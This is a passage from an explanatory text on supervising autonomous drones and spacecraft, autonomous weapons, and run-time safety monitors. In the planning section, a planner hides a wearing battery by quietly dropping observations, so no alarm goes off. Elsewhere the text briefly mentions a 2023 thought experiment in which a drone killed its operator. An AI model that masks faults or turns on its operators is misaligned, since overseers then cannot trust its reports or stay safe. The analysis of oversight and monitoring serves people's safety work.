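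Emergencies with a shared cause set a tighter limit on how many drones one operator can supervise. Suppose a gust front reaches five drones at once, each needs 30 seconds of help, and none can wait more than 60. The operator gets to the third drone after 60 seconds, but the fourth has to wait 90 and the fifth 120. The operator reaches only three in time, even if catching up on each drone's situation takes no time. For one person to run all five, the drones must be able to handle gusts alone or a second person must be on call.

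The number of drones per operator also affects whether the operator can use a veto in time. An operator who watches five drones in turn for 30 seconds each takes 150 seconds to complete a cycle. If a 20-second veto window opens at a random moment without an alarm, the operator will be watching that drone during some part of the window only one time in three ((30 + 20) ÷ 150). An alarm helps, but it takes the operator's attention away from whichever drone they were watching.

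### Operating a spacecraft that plans for itself

A probe at Neptune is out of reach for hours, so its operators cannot approve or veto anything during a flyby and must make their decisions beforehand and check the results afterwards. JPL spent two years studying how they could do this. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, by Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, describes an invented mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, with eight scenarios in which the probe would change its own plan. In one, it detects a plume erupting from Triton while mapping the surface and has to decide whether to observe the plume or continue mapping.

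Before a flyby, the mission team first states what it wants as goals and measures of progress. *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Chien and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of collecting more than 15 hours of magnetic measurements and, if there are plumes, making five observations at given Sun angles. If a complete campaign needs ten plumes, each one counts as 10% of the campaign.

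The team then predicts what the probe might do. They first enter what they are unsure of, such as how many plumes there are, how long each activity takes and how likely the camera is to fail. Software draws a value for each, simulates a flyby with a copy of the onboard planner, and repeats this with new values. It groups similar results and gives each group a probability. If the team dislikes the spread of results, they change the goals or priorities and run the simulations again.

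Six people tried this over three days. They had to add an observation of a newly discovered plume, which might be gone by the time the probe arrived, to a plan that was already full. Their predictions came from 10,000 simulated outcomes. Adding the plume observation cut the chance of getting one scientist's existing observation from almost 100% to 70%, and that scientist felt the observation had been compromised even though it would probably still happen. The chance of getting all three observations was 2%, which the early, rougher predictions had not shown. One scientist complained that a team could spend a month arguing over which observation to drop before finding this out.

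The scientists also argued about priorities instead of which observations to include, as a team would with a command sequence. They ranked everything they wanted and left the cut-off to the planner. The participant in the role of autonomy engineer said that the top items would almost certainly happen and the bottom ones almost certainly wouldn't, but that nobody would know where the cut-off fell until the spacecraft ran the plan.

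To test the participants' trust, the researchers then had the camera reset itself during the flyby. The probe photographed the new plume but only the lower-priority one of the two older targets. That can look like a planning error. To find out whether it was, the operators had to compare the probe's record with the predictions and work out which options the probe still had after the reset.

Such reconstruction is hard because the probe can't send everything back. If its software reports no plumes, there may have been none, or the detector may be set wrongly, and there is too little radio capacity to send all the pictures. The JPL team's answer is to calculate which explanation fits best. Suppose scientists expect a plume in 30% of looks, and a working detector catches 90% of plumes. It then reports nothing in 73% of looks, and the chance of 20 blank reports in a row is:

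**0.73²⁰ ≈ 0.0018**

If the chance that the detector was broken and could see nothing was 1% beforehand, those 20 reports raise it to about 85%. Triton may also have fewer plumes than scientists expected, and the calculation should include that possibility. Even so, the team would have good reason to use radio capacity for a few of the original pictures.

Verma, Ingham and colleagues (2022), in *Operations for Autonomy*, describe a later test in which eight scientists and operators worked through two simulated Triton flybys and investigated several onboard faults. They report that the tools supported the work and helped users gain trust in the software. Rossi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Operations for Autonomy*, found that once operators had reconstructed what the probe did, much of the remaining analysis was the same as for any other spacecraft. However, behaviour now counted as normal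 if it fell within a family of acceptable outcomes, rather than if it matched a single prediction.

Rossi and colleagues recommend a new role, the autonomy engineer, for both planning and analysis. This person knows what the team asked for and how the planner works, and can explain to a scientist why the probe skipped an observation. People in different roles want different explanations. A scientist may want to know which goal took priority, while a power engineer may want to know what drained the battery.

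Both tests are limited as evidence. They used mock-ups of the tools, and in the first test a member of the research team clicked through the screens at the participants' request. Two of the six participants, including the autonomy engineer, came from the project and already knew the scenario. The tests therefore show that operators can follow the process when the right information appears on the screen, but they leave open the harder question of whether working software can produce that information from patchy data in time for the next flyby. By 2023 the team had built a working version of the task network editor, and planners on CADRE, a project to send small rovers to the Moon, had started using it.

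### How a planner can hide a failing part

A planner that works around problems can hide a failing part, as with the drone that skipped its optional picture on every flight. Suppose a probe's battery should supply 100 Wh during each flyby, and each observation uses 10 Wh. As the battery slowly wears out, the planner schedules fewer observations to stay within what the battery can supply.

| Flyby | Battery supplies | Observations made | Charge left | Charge left with a healthy battery |
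|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 Wh | 10 | 0 Wh | 0 Wh |
| 2 | 96 Wh | 9 | 6 Wh | 10 Wh |
| 3 | 91 Wh | 9 | 1 Wh | 10 Wh |
| 4 | 87 Wh | 8 | 7 Wh | 20 Wh |
| 5 | 82 Wh | 8 | 2 Wh | 20 Wh |

A fixed sequence of ten observations would have run out of power on the second flyby, and people would have investigated the failure. With the planner, every scheduled observation succeeds and no alarm goes off. Scientists lose only their lowest-priority pictures, which they knew they might not get.

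The last two columns give a better warning than the number of observations, which can also fall for harmless reasons. Castano and colleagues propose that operators select the simulated flybys in which the probe did the same things as the real one, and compare the real battery level with the levels in those simulations. In the table, this comparison shows a shortfall of 4 Wh on the second flyby, when the probe has lost only one observation. Comparing the battery level with all the simulations would be much less sensitive, because in some of them the probe used more power.

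### Whose purpose the vehicle serves

People who operate such a probe can easily start saying that it "wanted" the plume more than the map. Intentionality is philosophers' word for the way thoughts, words and pictures are about something. A sentence about Triton is about Triton only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A person's thought about Triton seems to be about Triton without depending on anyone else, which philosophers call original or intrinsic intentionality.

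John Searle argued that the symbols a computer processes have meaning only for the people who program and use it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions and get sensible answers, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. On this view, the goal "photograph the roof" has meaning only for the drone's crew.

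Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that human purposes are derived, as a robot's are. He imagined someone who builds a robot to carry and protect them through centuries of hibernation. The builder can't foresee every danger, so the robot must find its own energy, predict what others will do and set its own smaller goals. All its purposes still come from the builder's wish to survive. But Dennett argued that evolution built humans in much the same way, to preserve genes. If this origin doesn't make human purposes second-rate, being derived doesn't make a robot's purposes second-rate either. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it does.

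Searle's side can answer that the two cases differ because the robot's builder has purposes to pass on and evolution doesn't. They can also say that a useful way of predicting a thing doesn't show what is going on inside it. Few people think that a thermostat wants anything, even though it is convenient to say that it "wants" the room at 20 °C. Dennett accepted the comparison and held that a thermostat and a person differ in degree.

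Some software uses these words as technical terms. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), described human intentions as commitments. Someone who has decided to fly to Paris stops weighing up other destinations and starts working out how to get to the airport. Engineers turned this into the belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, which Rao and Georgeff describe in *BDI Agents* (1995). In a drone, the beliefs would be the state estimate, the desires would be the goals it might pursue, and an intention would be a plan that it has adopted and stored. The software repeats a cycle:

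1. It updates its beliefs from the sensors.
2. It lists the goals that it could pursue now.
3. It discards those that conflict with its current intentions, unless there is a reason to reconsider.
4. It adopts a plan for a remaining goal, which becomes an intention.
5. It carries out the next step of an intention.

The designer chooses how readily the drone gives up an intention. A blindly committed drone keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded one also gives up if it believes success is impossible, and an open-minded one gives up if the goal no longer applies. If smoke permanently covers the warehouse roof, the blindly committed drone keeps trying until something else stops it, such as its battery rule.

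Storing commitments in this explicit form makes it easier to explain what the drone was doing and gives engineers something definite to verify. But an "intention" here is an entry in a data structure. Calling it an intention doesn't settle the dispute between Searle and Dennett, and the entry is not evidence of intent in the sense a court would need.

Most questions of responsibility don't depend on which side is right about the drone's "intentions", because both agree that the drone got its goals from people. The owner wanted the picture, the crew wrote the specification, and the software company decided how the planner would choose between goals. A drone can therefore act on decisions that its crew never discussed, such as the company's choice of strict priority over total value. When something goes wrong, the owner, the crew and the company are the people to ask.

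When a drone causes harm, there may be no single person to blame. A designer may have taken every reasonable care and still have missed a rare combination of events. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. He was writing about learning systems, whose makers may be unable to predict what they will do. Even if Daniel Dennett is right that a drone has goals in the ordinary sense, the drone isn't necessarily responsible for them, since dogs have goals too and people hold their owners responsible.

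The person who pressed the button is not necessarily responsible for the outcome. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The second Watchkeeper crew selected the master override that blocked the automatic abort, but the manufacturer had not told the Army's operators about its own restriction on landing in such cloud. To judge how much a pilot's approval counts, investigators need to know what was on the screen, how long the pilot had to answer, and whether a refusal would have changed what the aircraft did.

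## Drones that select their own targets

Drones called autonomous in headlines differ in how much of target selection people have delegated to the software. Target selection is the decision to attack a particular object or group of objects. A pilot who approves an attack may have picked out one vehicle on a screen, or may only have launched a drone towards a district where enemy vehicles are likely to be.

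| Arrangement | What the drone decides | What the person knows when deciding | What the person can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen object: a person picks out one vehicle or building | How to reach it | What the object looked like shortly before the attack | The attack, while the link holds |
| Area and class: a person sets a zone and a type of target | Which object in the zone to attack | What is usually in the zone, and how well the software recognises the type | The attack, if the drone reports its choice in time over a working link |
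| Open choice: a person only launches the drone | Where to look and what counts as a target | How the drone behaved in tests | The mission, while the link holds, though the person may not know what it is about to attack |

### What people choose and what they know

When a person has seen and chosen the target, the software only has to track it. Nordic Wing, a Danish manufacturer, describes its Raptor attack drone this way in Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true*. The Raptor receives an image and a position, a person confirms the target at the handover, and the drone completes the approach. If it can't find the target, or loses its radio link for a prolonged period, it destroys itself in the air instead of attacking.

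One approval can also cover several targets. Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* describes a test in Florida, largely in the words of the software's maker, in which one soldier assigned objectives to a group of drones and authorised a coordinated strike on three targets. The software handled navigation, formation and the final approach. If an operator examines three targets in turn for 20 seconds each and then approves them together, the operator last looked at the first target 40 seconds before approving the strike. A car at 50 km per hour travels more than 500 m in that time.

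With an area and a class, nobody needs to see the target before the drone attacks it. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions nobody knew at launch, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) points out. In temporal logic, the limits on such a drone might be:

**G (attack → in zone ∧ before deadline ∧ recognised as target type)**

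The 2023 thought experiment about a drone that killed its operator lacked a rule requiring current approval for every shot. With a drone that selects its own targets, a person gives approval once, in advance, for objects that nobody has looked at. The last condition also depends on the software's judgement, so if the software mistakes a farmer's lorry for an army lorry, the attack still satisfies the formula.

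A drone with an open choice of target is not limited to a set zone or type of target. Its range and training still restrict it, but nobody set those restrictions for this mission. If a commander told it to stop supplies reaching the enemy, it might pick a fuel lorry, a bridge or a petrol station, any of which would serve the stated goal. The commander's intent also includes whether the petrol station is an acceptable target, and the drone would have to guess that.

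### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small winged Russian drone, hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August the New York Times reported that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believed an experimental AI system had guided the drone.

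By their account, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises, people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. As it got close, the software was to choose the exact object to hit, such as a propane tank. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before it reached its target.

The evidence comes from several drones, and some of it is much more direct than the rest.

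| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered drones had cameras but no control antennas, and the group of about six drones sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering by radio | Whether the software chose a target or just flew to a stored position |
| Reporters photographed Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia identified them | The drones could run image recognition | What software they ran |
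| The computer held pictures of the terrain | The drone could keep to its course by comparing them with the ground | How it chose what to hit |
| Ukrainian experts read code that listed types of target | Developers had trained the software to find and attack certain objects | Whether the drone that killed three people ran the same code |

On 1 July, five days before the strike, the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov reported that a Molniya with no antenna, only a camera and a computer, had attacked a Ukrainian site, according to InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026). A missing antenna and an onboard computer don't prove that a drone selects its own targets. Drones that fly to fixed coordinates or that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable don't need an antenna either, and Nvidia told the Times that its chips have many uses. ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано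 в Україні* reports that Ukrainian commanders first assumed the drones were autonomous because they had computers and no antennas, and that further investigation then confirmed it.

The code is therefore the most important evidence, but its connection to the fatal drone is less clear than the headlines suggest. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the data came from drones that had not exploded, whereas the one that killed three people had. Meduza says the unencrypted computer came from the drone that struck the city, but notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the Times article. The investigators' conclusion is probably right, since drones of the same type were attacking the same city in waves. The claim that the drone chose propane tanks that day is more speculative, and ZN.ua calls them only the probable target.

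Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Humans were out of the loop only for the last part of the flight. They had already chosen the petrol station, so people had set both the area and the class of target, and the area was very small. Another country may have carried out such an attack earlier. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a link to an operator, though it did not establish that one had killed anybody in that way.

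If the account is correct, the drone's steering around obstacles failed, but its target recognition may have worked perfectly. The danger to people nearby came mainly from the order, because with better steering the drone would have hit a propane tank at a petrol station instead of a wall.

Ukraine dates the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia to May. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the Times that Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea of systems that select targets. As of late August, Meduza knew of no deaths from the Ukrainian tests.

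### A Swedish test with a pilot on standby

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snowy test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. The drone was an ALMA from the arms company BAE Systems Bofors and ran software from the Swedish firm Scaleout Systems. The strike became widely known only in September. The drone relied on a map drawn by people, according to the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026).

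People also set the other limits and pressed the button that started the run. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout but did not intervene, according to InternetUA. The software therefore had about as much authority as investigators attribute to the software in Zaporizhzhia, which was to choose an object within an area people had chosen. But the Swedish pilot could presumably have called off the attack until the last moments. If the Molniya had no receiver, even someone who saw the student running could not have called it back after launch.

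The Swedish test provides little evidence of how well the software chooses targets. It was one attack on a prepared range, and BAE didn't mention the hit in its press release about the event. The test also didn't show whether the pilot works as a safeguard, because the pilot never had to step in. Earlier experiments on supervision suggest that people who watch reliable automation often miss its rare errors, so a standby pilot can't count as a full check until somebody has tested the drone with a wrong target in front of it.

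The ranking also depends on human decisions. The software ranks an armoured vehicle above a lorry only because somebody gave it numerical values, or examples to learn them from. As with the three surveys that compete for one battery, these values can look reasonable but leave out something the crew cares about, such as whether people are standing next to the vehicle.

Scaleout's method raises another difficulty, because a commander may send out drones whose software has changed since it passed its tests. 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* reports that the company can use new sensor data to adapt a model trained in the desert to city streets within a day. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, considers such rapid updates a lasting military advantage.

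### What software a drone can carry

Developers train the recognition software in these drones on a few types of object, which limits the types of target the drones can select, whether or not the commander thinks about such a limit. A general-purpose model, which can interpret a scene and a written order, wouldn't have that limit, so it would be technically possible to leave the choice of target open.

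Small drones can't carry the best of these models yet. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists memory, weight, power and speed as the main obstacles. Small models react quickly but can't handle many complex decisions. Large models can take context into account, but they are too slow for many tasks in flight, and nobody has shown that they work reliably in changing conditions.

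GovAI estimates that models as capable as the best current ones are at least one to three years from fitting on most drones, if hardware limits and efficiency trends hold. The estimate doesn't cover whether the models would run fast enough or make good decisions on a battlefield. GovAI expects armies to put advanced autonomy on a few large, expensive aircraft first, or to run it on computers elsewhere and send the results by radio.

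GovAI expects militaries to field less robust systems before software can match a human pilot, especially for tasks that don't involve killing and in places without civilians or friendly troops. If investigators are right about the Zaporizhzhia strike, it went well beyond that. It took place in a city and used a computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

### The US directive

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets out US policy on these weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It binds only the US military. The terms below come from the 2023 revision, and the Pentagon can change them without a vote in Congress.

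The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it, so the Swedish drone would qualify despite its standby pilot. The Raptor would be semi-autonomous, a category for weapons that engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

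The Zaporizhzhia case is harder to classify because it depends on what the operators intended, which the wreckage may not show. If they meant to hit the propane tanks at that station, they had arguably selected a specific group of targets, and the drone only chose among them. If they sent it there to attack whatever it recognised, it was autonomous.

Both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that the judgement can be about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who picks an empty stretch of sea, a type of warship and a two-hour limit may therefore have exercised enough judgement before launch.

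Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. Three officials must agree each time, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent.

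The directive also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. After a change to the software, including one that results from machine learning, the military must test the weapon again to check that its safety features still work. A drone whose model changed every day would need testing every day. Unless the tests became fast enough to keep up, commanders would be under pressure to treat a retrained model as the weapon they had already tested.

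### Meaningful human control

Critics of the directive argue that the word "appropriate" sets no minimum. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 proposed a different standard, "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on would not have meaningful control, because they know nothing about what the weapon will hit.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible and to the morally relevant facts. A drone that continues its attack when a school bus pulls up fails this condition. The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for it. If the designer knows the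 software's weaknesses but not where the commander will use it, and the commander doesn't know the weaknesses, this condition may not be met even though everyone involved was competent.

The International Committee of the Red Cross made more specific proposals in 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people. For the rest, it proposes limits on types of target, duration, area and scale, together with supervision that lets a person intervene in time. The table compares how the two approaches would probably treat four drones.

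| Drone | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the approach to a vehicle that a person chose | No senior review | Outside the proposed ban |
| Attacks tanks in an uninhabited area for two hours, under supervision | Allowed after review and testing | Allowed within limits |
| Does the same with no link | Could still pass review | Probably fails the supervision requirement |
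| Attacks anyone who appears to carry a rifle | Could pass review if its use would be lawful | Banned |

Both approaches take into account decisions made before launch, and both treat area and time as important limits. They differ in the last two rows, where the directive depends on officials to reject a bad weapon, while the Red Cross would ban it in advance. A fixed rule is easier for other countries to check, but it could also forbid some attacks that endanger only enemy soldiers, a drawback its supporters should admit.

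### The arguments

Opponents of autonomous targeting first argue that it is unpredictable. Image recognition can fail on scenes unlike those in its training data, and an enemy will deliberately create such scenes. The best reply is that narrow limits make a simple weapon predictable. A drone that responds only to military radar, over open water, for one hour, may be easier to predict than a frightened soldier. This is a good defence of some weapons, but it depends entirely on the limits and does not support weapons that choose targets without them.

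Speed is the strongest reason to take people out of some decisions. Suppose a ship detects four missiles 6 km away, each flying at 300 m per second. They will arrive in 20 seconds, and if the defences need half of that time to aim and fire, a person has 2.5 seconds to judge each missile. But this argument applies only to threats that are already on their way. Whoever planned the Zaporizhzhia strike could have taken a week over it, because the target was a petrol station, which doesn't move.

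If a person must approve every attack, an enemy can stop a drone from attacking by jamming its radio. Defenders of human control can answer that the person may choose the target before the drone loses contact, such as a building before launch or a vehicle before the drone enters the jammed area. But this doesn't help with a vehicle that the drone first finds inside that area, so the rule means giving up some attacks that might have succeeded.

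The software is also likely to be at its weakest where the drone's link is jammed. According to GovAI, the most sophisticated models will probably have to run on computers outside the drone. Losing the link would therefore cut off both the human operator and the better model, leaving the small onboard model to choose the target alone. Jamming makes the onboard software necessary without making it more accurate, though supporters of autonomy often present jamming as a reason to trust it.

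The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and some researchers think machines could eventually do this better than soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot has no fear for its life and no desire for revenge, so it can hold its fire until the target has been clearly identified. Opponents reply that the law also requires attackers to judge whether a target is lawful and whether the likely civilian deaths would be excessive. Software that correctly identifies a propane tank every time may still have no basis for making either judgment.

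Accuracy figures can mislead even for plain recognition. Suppose software flags 95% of military lorries and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. The share of flagged lorries that are civilian depends heavily on the mix of lorries where the commander sends the drone.

| Area | Military lorries | Civilian lorries | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
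| Road near the front | 40 | 10 | 38 | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| Town | 4 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 10 | 72% |

The same software is very accurate on the road but wrong nearly three times out of four in the town. In this example, the person who draws the zone contributes more than the software to telling targets from non-targets, so a test score for the software is of little use without information about the area where an army plans to use it. A human check would help most in the town, if the person has time to look.

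The remaining dispute is about the responsibility gap. Opponents fear that nobody will be held responsible for an attack, because the commander can say they never chose the target and the designer can say they never ordered the attack. Supporters reply that commanders are already responsible for weapons whose exact victims they can't see. An artillery officer who shells a crowded town, for example, is still to blame even if nobody aimed at a particular house.

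That reply is largely convincing when a commander sets the area and class of target, because investigators can examine the decision to attack that type of target in that zone at that hour. It is weaker if the commander chose sensible limits and the software made an error that nobody could have foreseen, since many war crimes require intent or knowledge. If the drone's choice were left open, investigators would have little to examine except the decision to launch. In Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, somebody chose a petrol station and is responsible for that choice, however the drone picked its final target.

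### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014. In 2023 they asked an expert group to formulate elements of an international instrument, leaving open whether it should be a treaty or a non-binding text. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

Drafting these elements doesn't in itself forbid any weapon. A non-binding text could still give armies a common definition and a standard that their own lawyers and allies could hold them to. A treaty would go further, but only for the states that joined it. In either case, the limits that people set before launch will be hard to check, because they are in the drone's software and in orders. Anyone who finds a drone can see that it has no antenna, but investigators could read the software in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage only because some of the drones failed to explode and nobody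 had encrypted the data.

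## Safety limits enforced during flight

A limit that people set before launch, such as a geofence or an attack zone, protects people only if the vehicle stays within it. Engineers may be unable to prove in advance that it will, because the steering software can be too complicated to check in full, especially if it learned from examples. They can instead use run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor overrides the steering software just before the vehicle breaks a limit.

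### A complex controller and a simple backup

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture. Suppose the warehouse drone has a learned controller that flies well in gusts but that nobody fully understands. A Simplex design would have four parts:

- The complex controller flies the drone nearly all the time.
- The backup controller does only one thing, which is to brake to a hover.
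- The monitor compares the drone's position and speed with the limits many times a second.
- The switching rule determines when the backup takes over and when it hands control back.

Engineers first proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on dangerous equipment and updating software on running systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

The monitor must act before the drone reaches the fence. A drone 1 m from the fence and flying toward it at 12 m/s has broken no rule yet, but it can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes between admissible states, where the vehicle currently meets every limit, and recoverable states, where the backup can keep it within those limits from then on. The monitor has to keep the drone in recoverable states. It checks only at intervals, so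 it must also allow for the worst command the complex controller could give before the next check.

| Part | What engineers must prove |
|---|---|
| Backup | From any recoverable state, it keeps the vehicle in recoverable states |
| Monitor and switching rule | They bring in the backup while the vehicle is still recoverable, whatever the complex controller commands |
| Complex controller | Nothing |

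Developers can therefore retrain or replace the complex controller without repeating the proof. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) still want some confidence in that controller. They advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the parts it adds can fail too.

In some designs, even the backup is unproved. It proposes an escape path, which the monitor simulates and accepts only if it is safe. If the backup later fails to find a new path, the vehicle follows the last one the monitor accepted. The monitor and its simulation must therefore be proved instead of the backup.

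The proof also assumes that the backup and monitor keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller, so a crash of the shared operating system could stop the controller, backup and monitor at once. *S3A* (2012) describes one remedy, which is to put the backup and monitor on a separate chip.

### The ASTM standard

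ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets requirements for run-time assurance on drones. It adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor and backup use them. It also requires two boundaries. The outer one is the safety limit, and crossing it counts as a system failure. The inner one is the threshold at which the backup takes over. The gap between them must be large enough to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

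Designers must also work out the range of conditions in which both the monitor and a backup work, because the protection applies only there. If the monitor can detect obstacles in time at up to 12 m/s, and the backup can stop the drone from up to 15 m/s, the drone is protected only up to 12 m/s. The standard forbids operators from relying on the system outside that range.

Manufacturers can use F3269 to argue for certification of a drone with unproved software. The 2021 edition was partly intended to let them upgrade that software later with few changes to the approval. The standard advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

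### Stopping at a geofence

Suppose the warehouse drone is flying straight at the geofence around the playground at 12 m/s, and it can slow down by 4 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is:

**speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 144 ÷ 8 = 18 m**

The monitor has to act earlier than that. If half a second passes between the sensor reading and the start of braking, the drone covers another 6 m. Its position estimate may also be off by 3 m. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup when the fence is still 27 m away.

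| Speed | Stopping distance | Delay of 0.5 s | Position error | Monitor must act at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 4.5 m | 3 m | 3 m | 10.5 m |
| 12 m/s | 18 m | 6 m | 3 m | 27 m |
| 18 m/s | 40.5 m | 9 m | 3 m | 52.5 m |

Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, so a fixed 27 m threshold would be too short at 18 m/s and would waste space at 6 m/s. The required distance also depends on how quickly the drone can decelerate. If a tailwind reduces its deceleration to 3 m/s², braking alone takes 24 m, and a drone that started with a 27 m allowance could end up 6 m beyond the fence.

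### Braking gradually

Full braking at the last moment is safe but abrupt. It can blur a picture or wear out parts, and it takes all control away from the main software. A control barrier function allows a gentler response. For a drone flying towards a fence, it can be:

**h = d − v²/(2a)**

Here d is the distance to the fence, v is the speed towards it and a is the strongest braking available. The last term is the stopping distance, so h is the distance that would be left if the drone braked fully now. At h = 0 the drone has to brake fully at once, and if h is negative it can't stop before the fence.

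The software, called a safety filter, limits the rate at which h can fall to αh, where α (alpha) is a number the designer chooses. If α is 0.5 per second, a drone with 12 m to spare may lose that margin at up to 6 m per second, but one with 2 m to spare may lose it at only 1 m per second. The margin therefore shrinks more and more slowly and, in theory, never drops below zero.

To turn this rule into a command, let u be the drone's acceleration towards the fence, so that a negative u means braking. The distance d falls at a rate of v, and the stopping distance grows at a rate of vu/a. Together they change h at a rate of −v − vu/a. This must be no lower than −αh, which gives, for a drone moving towards the fence:

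**u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)**

At 12 m/s and 30 m from the fence, h is 30 − 18 = 12 m. With α at 0.5 per second, u can be at most 4 × (0.5 × 12 ÷ 12 − 1) = −2 m/s², so the drone must brake at 2 m/s² or more. The table compares this filter with a switch at the same speed, without accounting for delay or position error.

| Distance to fence | h | Braking the filter requires | Braking with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
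| 42 m | 24 m | 0 | 0 |
| 36 m | 18 m | 1 m/s² | 0 |
| 30 m | 12 m | 2 m/s² | 0 |
| 24 m | 6 m | 3 m/s² | 0 |
| 18 m | 0 m | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |

A real drone would slow down on the way, so it would not go through these rows one after another. The filter changes only commands that break its limit. At 30 m, it would leave a command to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged, but it would replace a command to speed up with braking at 2 m/s².

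A larger α makes the filter act later and more sharply. With α at 2 per second, a drone flying at 12 m/s wouldn't have to brake until it was 24 m from the fence. To allow for delay and position error, the designer can subtract 9 m from the measured distance, which moves the point of full braking at 12 m/s back to 27 m from the fence.

Engineers disagree about which method is smoother in practice. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter (abrupt jumps in the commands) with switches, and write that barrier filters eliminate it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering and the computing required as problems of barrier filters, and favours Simplex where computing power and time are short. The smoothness in the table assumes an ideal filter that acts continuously on exact measurements. A drone's computer works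 in steps on noisy measurements, so a barrier filter should be tested on the actual hardware before anyone relies on its smoothness.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The strongest evidence for run-time assurance comes from aircraft with people on board. In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot of an F-16 fighter fills the role of the complex controller. The system continually predicts the path the jet would take if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the jet will clear the terrain.

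In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet dropped from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 ft (900 m) above the ground.

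The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third, because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot in a study of the system said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so, leaving them with no protection. To find out when a pull-up would feel necessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable. They concluded from the results that the system should step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 m in that time.

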